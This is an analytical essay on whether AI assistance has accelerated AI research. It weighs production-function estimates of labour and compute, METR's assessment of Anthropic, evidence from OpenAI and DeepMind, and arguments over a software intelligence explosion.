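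This is good evidence that many useful ideas take little compute to test, but weaker evidence about progress as a whole. The catalogue counts innovations without weighting them by value, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gain in efficiency up to 2023 to just two changes. Losing the more valuable half of the innovations could therefore remove far more than half of the progress. The catalogue also includes only ideas that worked well enough for Meta or DeepSeek to adopt, so it leaves out the compute that laboratories use on ideas that fail.

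### How well one input can replace the other

Economists describe this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage by which a cost-minimizing firm changes the ratio of its inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. When the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for a fixed supply of compute indefinitely. When it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less, and progress approaches a limit that only more compute can raise. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

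In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much compute each company used per researcher with the cost of compute relative to researchers. If companies buy a lot more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper, the two must be fairly easy to substitute for each other. They got an elasticity of about 2.6.

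They then redefined research compute as the number of experiments close to the size of the largest current models that a company can afford. This is the relevant measure if researchers learn only from experiments of that size. Leading models have grown so fast that a bigger budget may not buy more of these experiments. With this definition, the estimate fell to about zero. Data from the same companies and years therefore imply either that compute hardly limits research or that research can't speed up without more of it, depending on whether small experiments are informative enough.

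The prices used in these estimates are also doubtful. AI researchers receive much of their pay in company shares, whose value has risen enormously, and some laboratories get their compute through partnerships with investors instead of buying it at market prices.

### Working through one production function

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, uses a function with an elasticity of exactly 1 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

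pace of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour, compute and pace are all expressed as multiples of their current levels. "Labour" means how fast the staff work, so a value of 10 means that employees think, write, code and hold meetings ten times as fast. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less. The exponents add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by ten multiplies the pace by ten. Ten times the labour alone gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the pace, and ten times the compute alone gives 10^0.45, or about 2.8 times.

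The exponents are Greenblatt's judgement, not measurements. He also finds it somewhat plausible that they are 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute, or 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute. Tenfold labour would multiply the pace by about 5 in the first case and about 2 in the second. The function describes the pace at one moment and doesn't account for how improvements tend to get harder to find.

Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If staff worked four times as fast, algorithmic progress would be 4^0.55, or 2.15, times as fast, and overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. To double overall progress if training compute kept growing at the same rate, algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, so staff would have to work about 5.3 times as fast. With the alternative exponents, they would have to work either 3.7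 or 21 times as fast.

The elasticity matters even more than the exponents once the speed-up gets large. This table keeps Greenblatt's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, holds research compute fixed, and changes only the elasticity:

| Speed of staff | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| 100 times | 2.2 | 12.6 | 35 |

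If staff work twice as fast, the three assumptions give nearly the same pace, so small speed-ups can't show which assumption is right. If they work a hundred times as fast, the largest result is 16 times the smallest. Greenblatt trusts the function only for increases of less than about thirtyfold.

Anthropic seems to have assumed that compute limits progress much more tightly. In describing its model Claude Mythos Preview, it said that surveyed staff reported a productivity gain of about four times, and it estimated that doubling overall progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If "productivity" means what Greenblatt means by labour, a 40-fold gain that only doubles overall progress implies a labour exponent of about 0.25. Redwood Research points out that nobody outside the company knows what the survey asked.

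### The speed-up at Anthropic

Better evidence came in November 2026 with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test results, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

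The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

If the estimate is right, the speed-up was larger than many people expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

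In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated how much more research labour a doubling in the pace of AI progress would require. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. Because algorithms are one of two sources of progress, they would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and research compute matter equally, each has an exponent of 0.5, so labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so staff need more and more help to keep the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates the present gain in labour at tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic employees informally report.

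That agreement is suggestive, but people judge their own productivity poorly, and each step of the calculation relies on an assumed number. The calculation also assumes that research compute continued on its previous trend.

### Who paid for the experiments?

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, they produce more ideas than the company can test, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion. By Tadepalli's account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half once that expansion is counted.

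Greenblatt's function shows why. If AI makes researchers K times as fast and the company also multiplies research compute by K, the pace rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. On a logarithmic scale, labour supplies 55% of that increase and compute 45%. If labour and compute together explain the 80% that METR attributes to AI, AI's share is 44% and research compute's is 36%. AI's share would be larger if research compute grew less, for example 57% if it grew only by the square root of K.

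This reading also requires a much smaller increase in how fast researchers work. To make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, they have to work 5.3 times as fast if research compute stays on its old path, but only 2.5 times as fast if it rises in step with labour.

The weak point is that Tadepalli infers the expansion from Anthropic's incentives. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show whether it happened, because training the final models and running experiments are separate uses of chips. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, but that total includes the cost of serving customers. To explain an acceleration, research compute would also have to have grown faster than before, since research at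 the old pace already relied on compute that grew every year.

Chips are also scarce, and Anthropic can't use the ones it moves to experiments for training or for serving paying customers. If extra research compute gets more expensive as the company uses more of it, a sensible manager would expand research compute by less than K.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate their compute, and includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Several years of such figures would show whether research compute departed from its trend at the same time as progress did.

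Even with complete figures, people could disagree about how much credit AI deserves. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had made it worth buying, AI caused the purchase, and one could credit AI with the full 80%. The effect of a government freeze on research compute is clearer. By Tadepalli's account, a large part of the acceleration would disappear, which is why Tadepalli favours regulating research compute. Barnett's finding that half of the innovations would have survived a strict cap suggests a freeze would matter less, though it covers earlier years, when people wrote nearly all the code.

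### The same jump, a year later

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread dating from 2024, nostalgebraist thinks the acceleration may have little to do with AI doing research. He points out that the industry's earlier doubling of pace, when reasoning models appeared in 2024, came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's jump to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Perhaps Anthropic just learned to use reinforcement learning on a large scale a year or so after OpenAI did.

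METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025, but it disagrees about what has kept the pace high since. The trend is a weak test of the two explanations. Help from AI should grow as models improve, while a new training method brings a single step up. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the jump, which looks like a single step. But if easy improvements are running out, as Cotra argues, growing help from AI could also produce a straight line, because each improvement would be harder to find than the last.

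On nostalgebraist's account, the cause of the acceleration is an algorithmic insight that gave companies a productive new use for compute.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

If AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, other companies with nearly equal models should have sped up too. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), another LessWrong comment thread, argues that they haven't, citing OpenAI's November report on its own research. Researchers' use of AI tokens had risen about 900% since July, and lines of code per contributor had risen with it, to about eight times the earlier level, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising.

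This is what one would expect if compute limits research, since AI can write an experiment's code but can't supply the chips to run it. It isn't proof, because researchers may be running larger experiments or choosing them better, and some of the extra code may have little research value. The experiment count also fits poorly with OpenAI's loss record, which shows the fastest improvement in 2026.

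According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. In late November, however, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

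The 88% figure suggests why automatic coding might add little. If a person still has to guide most changes, that person's time limits the pace, and "labour" in Greenblatt's function rises much less than the amount of code. DeepMind's steady index and Anthropic's doubling could both be accurate, because companies differ in how they use AI and in how far they had already taken reinforcement learning. But the evidence that AI has doubled the pace of research comes mainly from one company.

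### Software progress with a fixed supply of chips

The dispute matters most for what happens once AI can do all the research. Better AI would then find better algorithms, which would make still better AI, without waiting for new chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes one camp that expects this loop to produce several years of progress in one year, and another that thinks increasingly difficult research or a shortage of compute will stop the loop from reinforcing itself.

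In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson treats METR's result as moderate evidence for the first camp. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless training compute speeds up too. In the production function with an elasticity of 0.5 and Greenblatt's weights, no amount of extra labour can make algorithms improve more than 2.2 times as fast, and doubling overall progress requires them to improve 2.5 times as fast. The observed doubling therefore rules out this ceiling, but only if research compute stayed on its earlier trend, which Tadepalli disputes. A ceiling at several times today's pace, which Davidson finds more plausible, would not yet be visible.

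Scale-dependent improvements are a separate reason for doubt. Forecasters often judge whether the loop can sustain itself from a ratio:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

In many models, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. The estimates of r come from years when training compute was growing fast, which made scale-dependent methods look increasingly effective. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 when researchers discover it, but by a factor of 4 after training runs have grown a thousandfold. With fixed compute, the gain would have stayed at 1.1.

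Davidson accepts that this lowers r but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably compare each new model with methods only a year or so old. In a hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the new model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about 3.3 times. To simulate fixed compute, it should instead train a model with the 2026 methods on 10²⁵ FLOP. If matching that smaller model with 2025 methods would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the gain is 2.5 times.

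On a logarithmic scale, the correction reduces a year's algorithmic progress by about a quarter. In the mixture-of-experts example, where compute grew a thousandfold between discovery and measurement, it would remove over 90%. The argument therefore depends on the premise about how companies measure their gains, which Davidson describes as a guess. That premise doesn't support estimates that compare today's models with an LSTM or another old reference algorithm. Even a reduction of a quarter matters if r is close to the threshold, since it would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

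Anson Ho of Epoch AI, by contrast, suggests that some estimates of r are too low. They assume that efficiency grows threefold a year, but Ho's best guess is tenfold, which is about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale and would roughly double r. Ho also observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if most gains depend on scale. But the ratio can be misleading. For Stockfish, it was almost three times the long-run return.

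Neither correcting r nor any other change in measurement can solve the problem that some algorithms may come to light only when researchers train at a new scale, as the need for QK norm did. With fixed compute, AI researchers might never meet the difficulties that lead to such discoveries. Davidson acknowledges this possibility and thinks METR's result provides little evidence about it. METR saw no significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several potential bottlenecks.

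The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) is much more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Keeping up the current pace already takes exponentially more resources, and ideas keep getting harder to find, so better AI may be needed to stop progress from slowing. If the loop needs a strength of 1 to sustain itself, Naam's estimate implies a current strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which is far too low for either Davidson's or Ho's correction to raise it to 1.

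Naam published the estimate in September 2026, less than six weeks before METR's assessment. One of his arguments was that progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. A doubling at Anthropic weakens that argument if AI caused the doubling, but weakens it much less if the cause was extra research compute or the late arrival of reinforcement learning.
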